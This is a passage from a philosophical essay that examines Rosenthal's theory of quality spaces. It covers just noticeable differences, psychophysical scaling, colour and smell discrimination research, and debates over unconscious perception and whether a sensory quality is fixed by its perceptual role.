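Mixtures complicate this. Vanillin has a smell but no taste, and sugar has a taste but no smell. An experimenter could give someone sips of a vanillin solution, replacing a little more of the vanillin with sugar before each sip until only sugar was left. Young and colleagues expect that no single step would be noticeable, so smell and taste would count as one modality. They admit that the experimenter has to decide beforehand which substances she may mix.

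Their admission matters more than they suggest. She could do the same with heat and capsaicin, starting with a warm drink and letting it cool slightly each time she added more chilli. She could even do it with a light and a tone, dimming the light slightly each time she made the tone slightly louder. A chain of unnoticeable steps would then lead from something purely visible to something purely audible. Forbidding her from combining stimuli from different senses would rule this out, but she would then need to know already which sense each stimulus belongs to. Young and colleagues hope to find a rule based on the role of the qualities in perception. Until someone finds one, the test works best where researchers already agree about which stimuli go together.

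### Place and time

People can also tell apart sizes, shapes, locations and durations, and Rosenthal thinks these have mental qualities of their own. We see shapes and sizes because colours meet at boundaries. When the whole field of view is one uniform colour, people typically become disoriented and may hallucinate. Since each sense detects space through its own properties, such as colour for vision or pressure for touch, he would measure spatial JNDs separately for each sense. A person would then have one quality space for visible size and another for felt size. Rosenthal thinks we learn to align the two early in life, and cites as evidence the rare cases where something looks one size and feels another. He treats duration the same way.

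Clark disagrees about location. He argues that where a sound seems to come from is not one of its qualities, because a sound with exactly the same qualities could come from somewhere else. Rosenthal replies that this shows only that location differs from pitch, loudness and timbre. An experimenter can find the smallest shift in a sound's position that a listener notices, as with pitch, so by Rosenthal's premise there must be mental qualities of location too. Clark could accept the experiment and still deny that location is a quality, since he thinks perceivers represent places differently from qualities. But both could use the same map of what the listener can tell apart. For a bat, that map would have to include distance and direction.

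### Smell

The procedure assumes that an experimenter can make a change as small as she likes. She can do this with the wavelength of a light or the frequency of a tone, but the smallest change she can make to a molecule is to add, remove or replace an atom. People can nearly always smell the difference, so she can't make the change too small for them to notice.

Young and colleagues propose using mixtures. The experimenter would start with one mixture and gradually change the proportions of its ingredients until the subject could smell a difference. This also suits smell better because most natural smells are mixtures. The scent of a rose, for example, contains 275 kinds of molecule. In 2014, they knew of no one who had tried to build a space for smell from just noticeable differences (JNDs), and they blamed the failure of other attempts on the amount of data required.

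They also try to estimate how many dimensions the space would have. They assume a mixture usually smells somewhere between its ingredients, so two molecules and their mixtures lie on a line. They then place four molecules at the corners of a square and eight at the corners of a cube. The number of molecules doubles with each new dimension, so 1,000 would need about 10 dimensions and 100,000 about 17.

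This arrangement conflicts with their claim that the lines representing mixtures must not cross. They infer this from their report that nobody had found two mixtures of different molecules that people couldn't tell apart. But the diagonals of a square cross in the middle, so an equal mixture of the molecules at two opposite corners would smell exactly like an equal mixture of the other two. If every mixture had its own smell, four molecules would need a solid with four corners instead of a square, and 1,000 would need 999 dimensions.

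Some mixtures probably do share a smell. Young and colleagues cite Tali Weiss and her team, who found that mixtures of many randomly chosen molecules come to smell alike, although people can still, on average, tell apart mixtures of 30 or even 60. If a smell depends only on how strongly each of the roughly 400 types of human smell receptor responds, the space of smells needs no more than about 400 dimensions. The true number could be much lower, since several types of receptor contribute to our sense of temperature, yet its space seems to have one dimension, from cold to hot.

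A more practical difficulty is that smelling odours changes which ones people can detect and tell apart. Young and colleagues report that repeated exposure can enable people to detect and discriminate an odour they previously couldn't smell, and that people who become familiar with a mixture of two odours get worse at telling the two apart. An experimenter who tests someone on hundreds of mixtures could therefore change that person's quality space while mapping it.

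### Measuring a whole plane of colours

Research on colour is much further along. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2025) mapped how well eight people could tell colours apart across all of the equal-luminance plane that their monitor could display. On each trial, a participant saw three blobs, two of them the same colour, and picked the odd one out. Guessing would be right one time in three, and the experimenters defined the threshold as the colour difference at which participants were right two times in three.

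Even on a flat plane, there are many possible comparisons, because each of the two colours can vary in two ways. Hong and colleagues used about 6,000 trials per person. A computer program chose most of the comparisons as the experiment went on, picking those that would reveal most about the thresholds. The researchers then fitted a model that assumes a person's ability to tell colours apart changes smoothly across the plane. They could use it to predict how well that person would distinguish any two colours on the plane, including pairs they had not tested.

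To check these predictions, they gave each participant another 6,000 trials, which they did not use to fit the model. With the usual method, that was enough to measure thresholds for only 25 colours, in one direction each. The predicted and measured thresholds agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.84 across participants (range 0.73 to 0.96). The model slightly overestimated small thresholds and underestimated large ones. Participants were best at telling colours apart near grey, the colour of the background, and needed larger differences further from grey.

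Rosenthal's procedure is therefore less impractical than he suggests, if researchers are willing to fill the gaps by assuming smoothness. Simulations and preliminary data suggest that the method could cover all three dimensions of colour, a task that Erwin Schrödinger called "hopelessly difficult" in 1920. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are using it with people who have a form of red-green colour blindness, in *Comprehensive Characterization of Color Discrimination Thresholds in Deuteranopes*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues are studying how the thresholds change when the eye adapts to a different background, in *Chromatic Adaptation Systematically Reshapes Human Color Discrimination Thresholds*. Because of such changes, a map made against a grey background may not hold for the same person against a blue one.

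A complete map of thresholds doesn't make it any easier to infer mental qualities. Hong and colleagues model the larger thresholds away from grey as the result of noisier internal responses. But they point out that the responses could instead be equally noisy but unevenly spaced, or that both noise and spacing could vary. So knowing every threshold on the plane wouldn't show whether vivid colours are harder to tell apart because responses to them are closer together, noisier, or both.

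## Does discrimination also tell us how similar two experiences are?

Orange looks more like red than like green. Tests of just noticeable differences (JNDs) can't show this directly, because people with normal colour vision tell all three apart every time. Rosenthal thinks the tests show it indirectly. He says the similarity of two mental qualities depends on how many JNDs lie between the stimuli they let a person tell apart, and that similarity has no other measure. On this view, orange is more like red because fewer JNDs separate it from red than from green.

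Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, accepts JNDs as units but objects that they only tell us about pairs. He thinks researchers need similarity ratings, in which people say how alike two things look, to put experiences in order. Clark also defines a quality space by relative similarity. Yet in a passage that Lyre quotes with approval, Clark says that sensory systems work with differences, and that similarity is "naught but a failure to discriminate". Taken literally, this would make orange no more similar to red than to green, since people can tell orange from both. To explain why orange is more similar to red, Clark would need something like Rosenthal's chain of small steps.

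Lyre's objection is too strong as it stands. A single pair doesn't put anything in order, but the experimenter in the last section tested only pairs and found that six stimuli formed a ring. Rosenthal himself replies differently, explaining appearances in terms of perceiving, so he thinks that whatever orders the stimuli also orders the appearances. If he is right, the experiences have the same order as the lights, but this doesn't show that the number of steps between two experiences measures how different they are. Similarly, a train passenger who counts stations learns the order of the towns, but she can use her count to compare distances only if the stations are evenly spaced.

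### Adding up small steps

Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century physicist, started from Ernst Weber's finding that the JND is roughly a fixed fraction of the stimulus. In Lyre's example, the fraction for weights is 2%, so people can just tell 50 grams from 51, and 100 from 102. Fechner assumed that every JND adds the same amount to sensation. On that assumption, one can measure a large difference in sensation by adding up the JNDs within it.

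If Δ(*x*) is the size of the JND at intensity *x*, the number of steps from intensity *a* to intensity *b* is

*N* = ∫ₐᵇ d*x* / Δ(*x*).

Under Weber's law, Δ(*x*) = *wx*, where *w* is the fixed fraction. The integral is then (1/*w*) × ln(*b*/*a*), so the number of steps depends only on the ratio of the two intensities.

Suppose a person needs a 10% increase to notice that a light has become brighter. Starting from 100, the steps fall at 110, 121, 133, 146, 161, 177 and 195, so about seven steps separate 100 from 200. Starting from 200, each step is twice as large, so about seven steps also separate 200 from 400. Under Fechner's assumption, the two increases in brightness seem equal, although the second adds twice as much light.

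This partly solves a problem with step-counting from the last section, where the number of steps depended on the score the experimenter chose. If a more lenient criterion cut the fraction to 1%, each gap would contain about 70 steps instead of seven, but the two gaps would still be equal. As long as a change of criterion shrinks every JND in the same proportion, it changes the size of the unit but not the ratios between gaps.

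### Do equal numbers of steps look equal?

In the twentieth century, the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to give lights and sounds numbers in proportion to how intense they seemed. The numbers typically followed a power law,

sensation = *k* × intensityⁿ,

with a different exponent *n* for different kinds of stimulus. For the brightness of a spot of light in the dark, *n* is about one third. The cube roots of 100, 200 and 400 are 4.64, 5.85 and 7.37, so the increase from 100 to 200 adds 1.21 and the increase from 200 to 400 adds 1.52. If Stevens is right, the increase from 200 to 400 should look about a quarter larger, even though each increase spans seven JNDs.

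But people may not use numbers the way Stevens assumed. Someone who calls one light 10 and another 20 may only mean that the second is much brighter.

JNDs can't settle the matter either. A person notices a change in light when her sensation changes enough to stand out from its random variation. If this variation is the same at every brightness, a fixed Weber fraction implies Fechner's equal steps. But if the variation is always about a thirtieth of the sensation, Stevens's law would predict the same JNDs as Fechner's, because a 10% increase in light raises the cube root by about 3%, which is just enough to notice at any intensity. In general, the JND at a given intensity depends on the variation there divided by the rate at which sensation grows, and a discrimination test measures only that ratio. Hong and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their colour thresholds.

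Rosenthal can assume less than Fechner. He says only that similarity is "a function of" the number of JNDs, so fourteen steps need not look twice as different as seven. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. If it started at 1 for identical colours and halved every seven steps, colours seven steps apart would have a similarity of 0.5, and colours fourteen steps apart 0.25. The second seven steps would reduce similarity by only half as much as the first seven, but the number of JNDs would still rank every pair correctly by similarity.

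Rosenthal's view rules out that two pairs separated by the same number of steps could differ in similarity, as Stevens's two increases in brightness would. Rosenthal could reply that the two increases are equally large by definition, since only JNDs measure similarity. No observation could then count against his view, but it would no longer explain what people notice when they say that orange looks more like red than like green.

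### Colours far apart

Scientists have been trying to calculate large colour differences by adding up small ones since the nineteenth century. *Categorical colour geometry* traces the idea of a colour metric, a rule that gives every pair of colours a distance, to the mathematician Bernhard Riemann. He thought that physical space and colour space were the only continuous spaces of several dimensions in common experience. Hermann von Helmholtz then proposed a metric based on Weber's law. Colours vary in three ways, so many routes lead from one colour to another, and in a metric of this kind the distance between two colours is the length of the shortest route. According to *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, published in 2026, colour science still has no generally accepted perceptual metric.

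Colour categories may be part of the reason. Two colours on either side of the boundary between green and blue can look more different than two greens the same distance apart. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* finds that such effects get stronger as the differences get larger, which is hard to reconcile with the view that large differences are just small ones added together.

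The two pairs would refute Rosenthal, though, only if they were the same number of JNDs apart for the people judging them. Otherwise the green and the blue might look more different just because more steps separate them. Researchers often take their distances from a standard colour space instead, and these spaces are unreliable. *The origin of color categories*, which reports experiments on macaques, also confirmed that the widely used CIELUV space is not uniform for humans on its task. Its analysis of human data found both distortions from the colour space and cognitive biases.

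They also suspect that nobody can build a space in which equal distances mean equal differences on every task, for small and large differences alike. They attribute this to the idea itself, which they think doesn't fit how the brain uses colour, rather than to the available techniques. For their own purposes they settled for a space that was uniform on one task. If they are right, two colours may have no single degree of similarity for a JND count to measure. That would undermine Rosenthal's claim to have the only measure of similarity, but it would also be a problem for anyone who wants to replace his measure with a single set of ratings.

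### Drawing a map from comparisons

Rosenthal accepts multidimensional scaling as a practical shortcut for building quality spaces. A participant sees three samples and says whether A is more like B or more like C. Each answer gives an inequality. If the participant says B, for example, the distance from A to B is less than the distance from A to C. There are 60 such questions for six samples and 3,420 for 20.

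A computer then gives each sample a position in a space with a chosen number of dimensions, and moves the samples around until the distances agree with the answers as closely as possible. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

stress = √[ Σ(*d* − *t*)² / Σ*d*² ],

where *d* is the distance between two samples on the map, *t* is a target for that pair, and the sums run over all pairs. The computer chooses targets that are as close as possible to the distances on the map but keep the order that the answers require. If the map already has the right order, the stress is zero.

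Rotating, reflecting or enlarging the map changes none of the comparisons, so the answers don't determine its orientation or scale. They don't directly determine the number of dimensions either. Adding a dimension never makes the best fit worse, so researchers have to decide when the improvement is too small to justify another one.

Similarity comparisons can leave even the relative sizes of distances undetermined, as the ring of six stimuli shows. Suppose the creature's comparisons always matched the step counts, with fewer steps meaning greater similarity. A computer could then place the six stimuli at the corners of a regular hexagon with zero stress. If each side is 1 unit long, stimuli two steps apart are 1.73 units apart on the map, and opposite stimuli, which are three steps apart, are 2 units apart. Both measures put the pairs in the same order, but opposite stimuli are three times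 as far apart as neighbours by step count and only twice as far apart on the map. They differ because step counts follow the ring, while distances on the map are measured straight across the middle, where the creature may have no experiences. Adding more stimuli to the ring wouldn't resolve the difference, because the further apart two points are around a circle, up to halfway, the further apart they are in a straight line.

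In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) object more generally to reading distances off a map. If a metric fits a set of experiences, multiplying all its distances by any positive number gives another metric that fits. Researchers can even multiply the distances by an amount that varies from pair to pair. The result may no longer be a metric, but it still satisfies the conditions they usually set, provided they change the axioms to suit. Kleiner and Ludwig therefore require something in experience that corresponds to the structure and changes if and only if a change of experience fails to preserve that structure. People do seem to notice that orange is closer to red than to green, but it is much less clear that anyone experiences the difference between a distance of 1.73 and a distance of 2.

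Rosenthal has a different worry about scaling. Scaling fixes each quality by its similarity to all the others, but he wants to fix it by its nearest neighbours, so for him scaling is only a shortcut.

Rosenthal would also prefer to answer the questions about triads by counting JNDs. Clark objects that the distance between stimuli one JND apart varies from place to place, and Rosenthal replies that this variation is probably minor compared with that in any other measure. He thinks the alternative, asking people, makes the unreliability of introspection much worse. He grants that orange is plainly more similar to red than to green, but he thinks it is unclear how even to approach many other questions, such as whether red is more similar to turquoise or to forest green.

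The example isn't really about introspection, because a participant comparing three paint chips can attend to the chips and ignore her own experiences. Rosenthal allows that one could start with triads of physical stimuli. In a JND test, the experimenter can score the response because she knows whether the two chips differ. She can't score a triad this way, because she knows how the chips differ physically but not which physical differences should count most. She can still check whether the participant gives the same answer next week and whether other people agree. People would agree about orange, red and green, but they might not about red, turquoise and forest green. A map could be trustworthy where the answers are stable, but vague elsewhere.

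### When similarity doesn't behave like distance

Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, discusses Amos Tversky's criticism that similarity judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. In Tversky's best-known example, people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Judgements about countries draw on much more than perception. But if colour judgements were asymmetric in the same way, no map could reproduce them, because the distance between two points on a map is the same in both directions. Kob points to newer models that let the weight of each dimension change with the context. These models handle some of the context effects, but they no longer give a single fixed distance between two items.

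Researchers can also test whether people's judgements fit together as a geometry. In *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, Ennis and Zaidi (2019) asked people to set the colour halfway between two others. The midpoints of the four sides of any quadrilateral form a parallelogram, whose diagonals bisect each other. So if someone's judgements fit a geometry, she can start with four colours as the corners of a quadrilateral, find the midpoint of each side, and then find the point halfway between each pair of opposite midpoints. She should arrive at the same colour both times. She never has to say how large a difference looks. Ennis and Zaidi found that the geometry depended on the mental representation people used to judge similarity, so it is risky to treat a map based on one kind of judgement as *the* structure of colour experience.

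Kob describes a less direct method that uses reaction times. In two experiments, participants looked for a target picture of one category among a series of masking pictures from another. They took longer to find cars among houses than to find faces among houses, which suggests that cars look more like houses than faces do. Since the participants only had to respond to pictures, Rosenthal could count their reaction times as evidence from perceptual role. This test goes beyond JNDs because it compares pairs that people tell apart easily.

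Kob prefers measures like this partly because JNDs may track perception rather than experience. Rosenthal agrees that perception can register differences that a person isn't aware of. That makes it harder for him to treat the number of JNDs as the number of steps in how things look, since several perceptual steps might leave the appearance unchanged. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* goes further than Kob, arguing that nobody can find the structure of experience without some first-person access, "however indirect or messy". Without any, a researcher would have nothing to connect the reaction times with.

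### Similarity without words

W. V. Quine suggested a way to find out which stimuli a creature finds similar without asking it to compare them. If it has learned a response to stimulus A, and the response carries over to B but not to C, then A is more like B than like C for that creature. For example, a pigeon that has learned to peck a green disc for food might also peck a bluish-green disc but ignore a red one. Psychologists call this carry-over stimulus generalisation. Clark adopted the proposal and pointed out that it would work with animals that have no language.

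Rosenthal rejects it for two reasons. First, as Quine admitted, the resulting relation is "very disconnected", meaning that it doesn't apply to all stimuli. If the pigeon pecks both of the other discs, or neither, the test gives no result. Second, Rosenthal thinks that different responses would almost certainly give very different results. A pigeon that had learned to flee from green light might flee from many colours that it would never peck for food, because missing a danger is worse than missing a seed.

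An experimenter could fill many of the gaps by recording how often the pigeon pecks each disc instead of whether it pecks at all. The other problem is more serious, but Rosenthal gives no experimental evidence that it is fatal. Fleeing might spread to more colours than pecking does but in the same order, from green to bluish green and then to blue. If several responses spread in the same order, that would be good evidence of which colours the pigeon takes to be more alike, though it would not show how much more alike.

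Clark also mentions confusion rates, which record how often a creature mistakes one stimulus for another. Rosenthal doubts that they would provide similarity relations robust enough for scaling, and a simple calculation supports him when the stimuli are far apart. Suppose that a creature chooses correctly 75% of the time between stimuli one step apart, that sensations vary along bell curves of equal width, and that the steps add up. At ten steps apart, the creature would make a mistake about once in a hundred billion trials. At twenty steps, mistakes would be even rarer, but no experiment could detect the difference. Confusion rates therefore provide information about near neighbours and almost none about distant pairs. To compare distant stimuli, the experimenter has to chain near neighbours together, which Rosenthal's method already does.

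### One difference, how many qualities?

When Rosenthal counts steps, he assumes that each light in the chain produces its own mental quality and that the qualities are arranged in the same way as the lights. The philosopher Joshua Gert objects on empirical grounds. In a passage that Lyre quotes, Gert describes cells in the eye that can detect the contrast at an edge without detecting how much light comes from either side. Someone looking at two adjoining greys might therefore register that the left one is slightly lighter without having a different state for each grey. Rosenthal's premise that people can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different mental qualities would then be false.

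This also gives a simple explanation of the three greys in the last section, one that doesn't need overlapping regions. A person could tell only the first from the third because the contrast between neighbouring greys is too weak to produce a signal, while the contrast between the first and the third is strong enough.

The visual system also appears to reuse a limited range of responses as the light changes. A creature might have 100 levels of response to brightness, which cover intensities from 1 to 100 at dusk and from 100 to 10,000 at noon. If an experimenter let the creature adapt to the surrounding light before each test, she could chain together nearly 200 distinguishable lights and infer nearly 200 mental qualities, although the creature has only 100 responses.

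Rosenthal could have the experimenter keep the creature adapted to one light level and show the stimuli one at a time, with a gap between them. The creature would then have no edge to detect, and would have to retain something about one light to compare it with the next. But it would probably miss some differences that it notices when the lights are side by side. Rosenthal wants the finest differences a creature can detect, but the conditions that reveal them may be those that make it least clear that each stimulus has a quality of its own.

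Lyre quotes Gert as an ally. He thinks a quality space should represent relations anyway, and gives the example of someone who cools one hand, warms the other, and puts both into a bucket of lukewarm water. The water feels warm to the cool hand and cool to the warm one. Lyre says both sensations may be correct, since each represents the difference between that hand and the water. It would be hard to assign lukewarm water a single place on a map of felt temperature.

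### What still needs a comparison

Gert's objection casts much more doubt on the number of qualities than on their order. A signal that the left side of an edge is lighter still indicates which way the brightness changes, and a chain of such signals can run from black to white. Discrimination therefore supports claims about which stimuli lie between which others, if the experimenter holds the conditions steady. A geometry can consist of such facts alone, without distances, and *Categorical colour geometry* describes several attempts to build one for colour.

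Discrimination is also evidence of how many dimensions a space has. Stretching a rubber sheet changes the distances between points drawn on it, but the sheet still has two dimensions. In the same way, the colours a creature can tell apart can vary in three independent ways even if the steps between them seem larger in one part of the space than in another.

Along a single line, we can reasonably infer that a light grey is less like black than a middle grey is, because the path from black to the light grey passes through the middle one. But JNDs alone don't justify comparing distances on separate stretches of the line, such as a difference between two dark greys and one between two light greys, or comparing ten JNDs of hue with ten of brightness. Rosenthal has to say that differences with the same number of JNDs are equal. To find out whether they also look equal, someone has to compare the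 pairs, or at least respond to them in a way that depends on how different they seem.

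## Is a sensory quality fixed by its role in perception?

A person's ability to tell red things from orange ones is evidence about her sensory qualities, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Rosenthal thinks the connection is closer, because he holds that the mental quality of red just is the property of her visual states that lets her pick out red things.

He then uses the same role to explain how red looks to her. His argument has six steps:

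1. Mental qualities enable people to detect stimuli and tell them apart.
2. People can tell stimuli apart without being aware of perceiving them.
3. So one can say which mental quality a state has without mentioning awareness, by saying which stimuli it lets its owner tell apart.
4. How a quality appears to someone is how things seem to her when she perceives a certain kind of object.
5. Perceiving that kind of object involves telling it apart from similar ones.
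6. So one can describe how a quality appears in terms of its role in perception.

Rosenthal wants a quality's role in perception to settle which quality it is. This is a stronger claim than that qualities help people tell things apart, which hardly anyone would deny. Someone could object that the look of red helps people find ripe tomatoes but might be the same look if it helped them find something else, just as a front door key would still be the same key if its owner changed the lock.

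Rosenthal could do without step 2, the appeal to unconscious perception. An experimenter could identify a quality by the stimuli it lets people tell apart even if every quality were conscious, just as a birdwatcher can identify a nightingale by its song without mentioning the feathers that every nightingale has. Step 2 does give Rosenthal an argument against anyone who thinks that qualities are conscious by nature. If the quality a woman has when she sees blue can also occur when she isn't aware of seeing anything, then how it appears to her can't be what makes it that quality.

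In the experiments by Raffman, Beauny and Amerio, people consciously saw at least something of the stimuli, but Rosenthal needs a case in which they consciously saw nothing of them.

### A colour that nobody saw

*Colour constancy for an unseen surface* (Norman, Akins and colleagues, 2014) reported four experiments on whether people can register the colour of a surface without seeing it. The researchers distinguished the colour of a surface from the colour of the light coming from it, as Arend and Reeves did with their paper matches and hue matches.

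In the first experiment, ten participants saw a blue or green ring and identified its colour as quickly as they could. On half the trials, a coloured shape called the prime appeared in the same place 50 milliseconds before the ring and lasted for either 12.5 or 37.5 milliseconds. When a ring follows a brief shape this closely, people usually don't see the shape, but its colour can still speed up their response to a ring of the same colour.

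Norman and colleagues put the prime in light resembling direct sunlight and the ring in light resembling average daylight. They chose the colours so that the prime had the same surface colour as the blue ring but sent the same light to the eye as the green one. If the participants' visual systems had registered only the light, the prime should have helped with green rings. Instead, it gave blue rings an advantage of about 26 milliseconds when the prime was short and 31 milliseconds when it was long.

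The participants later watched a slowed-down demonstration of the primes and then tried to detect them. On each trial they rated from 1 to 8 how confident they were that a prime had appeared. None of them could detect the short primes, and two could detect the long ones.

The other experiments tested rival explanations. Participants might have learned to expect the change of light, so in the second experiment the light changed on a random subset of trials. The advantage for blue rings remained, as it did in the third experiment, where dark borders around the ring meant that the prime and the ring no longer had the same contrast with their background. In the third experiment, no participant could detect even the long primes. In the fourth, Norman and colleagues left the prime on long enough for people to see it and measured constancy on a scale from 0 to 1. People scored 0.65 when they judged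 the surface and 0.00 when they judged the light. If the eye had simply adapted to the change of light, the second score should also have been above zero.

With ten people in each experiment, a detection score near zero doesn't prove that nobody saw anything. The average score for the long primes in the first experiment was above zero, though not by enough to rule out chance. The short primes are better evidence, because their average score was almost exactly zero and the blue rings still had their advantage.

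Norman and colleagues conclude that people can perceive the colour of a surface without first having a conscious sensation of the light it reflects. They present this as a challenge to a view of colour vision that they trace back to Aristotle. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, draws a different conclusion and calls the finding decisive. He says that a conscious state matched an unconscious one in qualitative character, so the unconscious state must have had that character. (He also says that the stimuli matched in surface colour but not in "spectral reflectance", which must be a slip, since Norman and colleagues define surface colour by spectral reflectance. What differed was the light.)

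But the match was between a prime and a ring. No participant compared two of her own states, and the experimenters measured only how fast she responded. The participants' visual systems may have processed blue faster in the ring because they had just processed it in the prime.

The finding rules out the crudest explanation, that the eye only registered wavelengths. To favour the blue ring, the visual system had to allow for the lighting, and philosophers often treat this kind of constancy as a mark of perception. Norman and colleagues therefore give Rosenthal much better evidence than he would get from a prime that merely sent the eye the same light as the ring. They show that something in a person can distinguish surface colours without her knowing it, but they leave open whether that something is a sensory quality.

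### Did the participants perceive it?

Phillips (2018), in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, doubts that anyone has shown that unconscious perception occurs. He argues that researchers who think it has been shown face a dilemma, which depends on how they establish that someone was unaware of a stimulus. He doesn't claim to prove that all perception is conscious.

Some researchers rely on a person's report of whether she saw a stimulus. Phillips and Block point out in a joint debate that this approach faces the criterion problem, since a cautious person may deny seeing what she consciously saw. Other researchers use tests that caution can't distort, but these face what Phillips (2020), in a later summary, calls the problem of attribution. If a test shows that a person can't detect a stimulus at all, it is hard to say that *she* perceived it, rather than that some part of her visual system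 responded to it.

Norman and colleagues mostly avoid the criterion problem, because they used the confidence ratings to separate people's ability to detect the prime from their willingness to say it was there. But the problem of attribution remains. A participant who can't tell whether there was a prime can't point to it or wonder what it was. She does identify a blue ring slightly faster because of it, but her pupils also shrink when a room gets brighter, and nobody would say on that basis alone that she had perceived the change.

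Phillips thinks the dispute is partly about what perception is, which reaction times can't settle. He borrows a comparison with gold from the philosopher Mark Johnston. Gold consists of a chemical element, but a single atom of that element isn't golden. One could therefore say the element makes up gold only when there is enough of it to look like gold. Similarly, psychologists might discover a process that underlies all perception and also occurs unconsciously. Phillips says one could still hold that this process makes up perception only when it is conscious.

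This is a good reason not to treat unconscious perception as a plain experimental fact, but it weakens Rosenthal's position less than one might expect. Phillips can reserve the word "perception" for conscious cases and still accept that unconscious visual processing distinguishes blue surfaces from green ones. Whatever we call that processing, we can still ask whether the states involved in it have the same qualities as conscious visual states.

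A critic can answer that these states have no qualities because the processing is subpersonal, meaning that it happens in parts of the person's nervous system and isn't her own mental activity. Rosenthal's earlier reply was that this would leave conscious qualities with no role. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, he also accuses such critics of a double standard, because they explain similar abilities in two different ways.

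But similar results often have different causes. People blink by reflex when a puff of air hits the eye, and they can also blink on purpose. The reflex doesn't show that intentions do nothing in deliberate blinks. Rosenthal would need to show that conscious and unconscious discrimination are alike in more than their results, and even their results aren't obviously alike. A participant who sees a blue ring can name it, remember it and describe it to a friend, whereas the unseen prime only sped up her response by a fraction of a second.

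Marvan (2024), in *The Brain-Based Argument for Unconscious Sensory Qualities*, defends unconscious qualities but thinks they are often less fully connected to behaviour than conscious ones, so he relies more on evidence from the brain. For example, some patients with damage to the parietal cortex can see a face on their left when it appears alone, but not when an identical face appears on their right at the same time. The unseen face still strongly activates an area specialised for faces. Marvan infers that the conscious and unconscious states have the same qualities because the same area produces both.

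He also reports that unconscious responses in such areas are typically somewhat weaker. Even if the responses were identical, his opponents could say that a quality also requires activity elsewhere. He replies that the other areas known to take part in conscious vision don't respond specifically enough to particular contents to add the qualities themselves. That is a reasonable reply, but an area could be necessary for a quality without carrying detailed information about it.

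In *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, Berger and Brown distinguish mental qualities from mere registration in another way. They say that qualitative states, unlike the retinal states that detect edges, belong to the person, can be conscious, and typically cause thoughts about what the person perceives. Norman's prime produced a state that caused no such thoughts. Berger and Brown could say that the state belongs to a type that normally causes them, but they would then need to show that it does, which is what Rosenthal hoped to learn from the experiment.

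### "As it seems when one sees red"

Even if Rosenthal is right about unconscious qualities, he still has to connect a quality's role to how it appears. He does this by saying that someone has a subjective appearance of red when things seem to her as they do when she sees something red. She can have the appearance without seeing anything red, as in a dream. He thinks people have no other way to describe such appearances.

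His account would help someone who had seen most colours but not red. She could learn that red lies between orange and purple and try to imagine it. A woman blind from birth can't use the description this way. If she asks how red seems to sighted people, the answer "as it seems when one sees red" refers her to the experience she was asking about.

A description can identify a quality without saying what it is like. For example, a neighbour who has heard Anna's doorbell will know which sound "the sound of Anna's doorbell" refers to, and a stranger can find out by pressing the button, but the phrase doesn't tell the stranger what the bell sounds like. It would be odd to conclude that the sound's nature consists in being the sound of Anna's doorbell. Rosenthal moves from how people describe appearances to what appearances are. If there is no other way to describe them, that might be because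 their nature is relational, as he thinks, or because people can only identify them by referring to objects such as tomatoes.

The account also uses the notion it might seem to explain, since it says that an appearance consists in things *appearing* to someone in a certain way. Rosenthal admits that he takes the notion of appearing for granted and that a complete account would have to explain it. He offers three options: adding his own higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner is aware, in a suitable way, of being in it; adding some other theory of consciousness; or leaving the account as it stands.

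As it stands, the method can identify which appearance someone has, given that something appears to her, but it can't explain why anything appears to her at all. This omission matters to readers who hoped the method would turn facts about sorting into facts about experience. Rosenthal would say that he never claimed to do this without a theory of consciousness, and his paper supports him. But then the step from role to appearance works only for creatures that already have appearances.

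Rosenthal's higher-order theory fills the gap, but it makes what an experience is like depend on how a person is aware of her state, and she can be wrong about that state. Karen Neander and Joseph Levine asked what would happen if someone in a state with the mental quality of red were aware of it as a state with the quality of green. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal answers that she would say she saw green, and that this is what it would be like for her, although tests of her unconscious responses would show that her state had the quality of red.

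Rosenthal thinks this actually happens. In an experiment by John Grimes, part of a picture changed from green to red while people's eyes were moving, and 18% of them missed the change. Signals from the red light must have reached the visual cortex afterwards, so Rosenthal infers that these people had a mental quality of red while it still seemed to them that they saw green. They may instead have seen red and not noticed that it was new. Rosenthal calls this implausible and cites a replication in which people sometimes reported that they were still seeing the earlier item.

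If his reading is correct, a state's perceptual role fixes its mental quality but not what the experience is like on that occasion. Two people could be in states with the same role while one experiences red and the other green. Rosenthal can still say that the green appearance is the kind people normally have when they see something green, and so explain that kind of appearance by its normal role.

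### Role as a companion of quality

Nagel and Block object to Rosenthal's starting point. Nagel doubts that we can separate what an experience is really like from how it appears to the person who has it. If he is right, Rosenthal can't first identify an experience's quality by its role in perception and then add how it appears as a further fact.

Berger and Brown explain that Block regards some qualities as "mental paint": they may represent colours, although doing so is not part of their nature. A painter can use the same blue for the sky in one picture and a dress in another. Similarly, a quality that helps one person pick out red things might help another pick out something else.

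This view has much to recommend it, because people who ask what fills a role usually expect an answer that goes beyond the role. A doctor who learns that a drug relieves headaches will still want to know what is in it, and two drugs with the same effect may have nothing else in common. Someone looking at a red tomato seems to know something about what fills the role, because she is experiencing it. If Rosenthal describes only what the quality does, Block can object that he has left out what she already knew about it.

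In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal (2025) respond to the comparison between mental qualities and paint. They argue that people can identify paint without knowing what it represents, but nobody can effectively identify a mental quality apart from the property it helps people perceive. They think introspection is a very rough guide to these qualities and probably relies on discrimination without our noticing.

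Rosenthal and Berger may be right about how people identify qualities. But if they infer that a quality depends on its role because we have no better way to identify it, they make the same mistake that Rosenthal criticises his opponents for in *Qualities and Consciousness*, which is to infer the nature of qualities from how people know about them. Astronomers first identified some planets by their effects on the orbits of others, but nobody thought the planets consisted in those effects.

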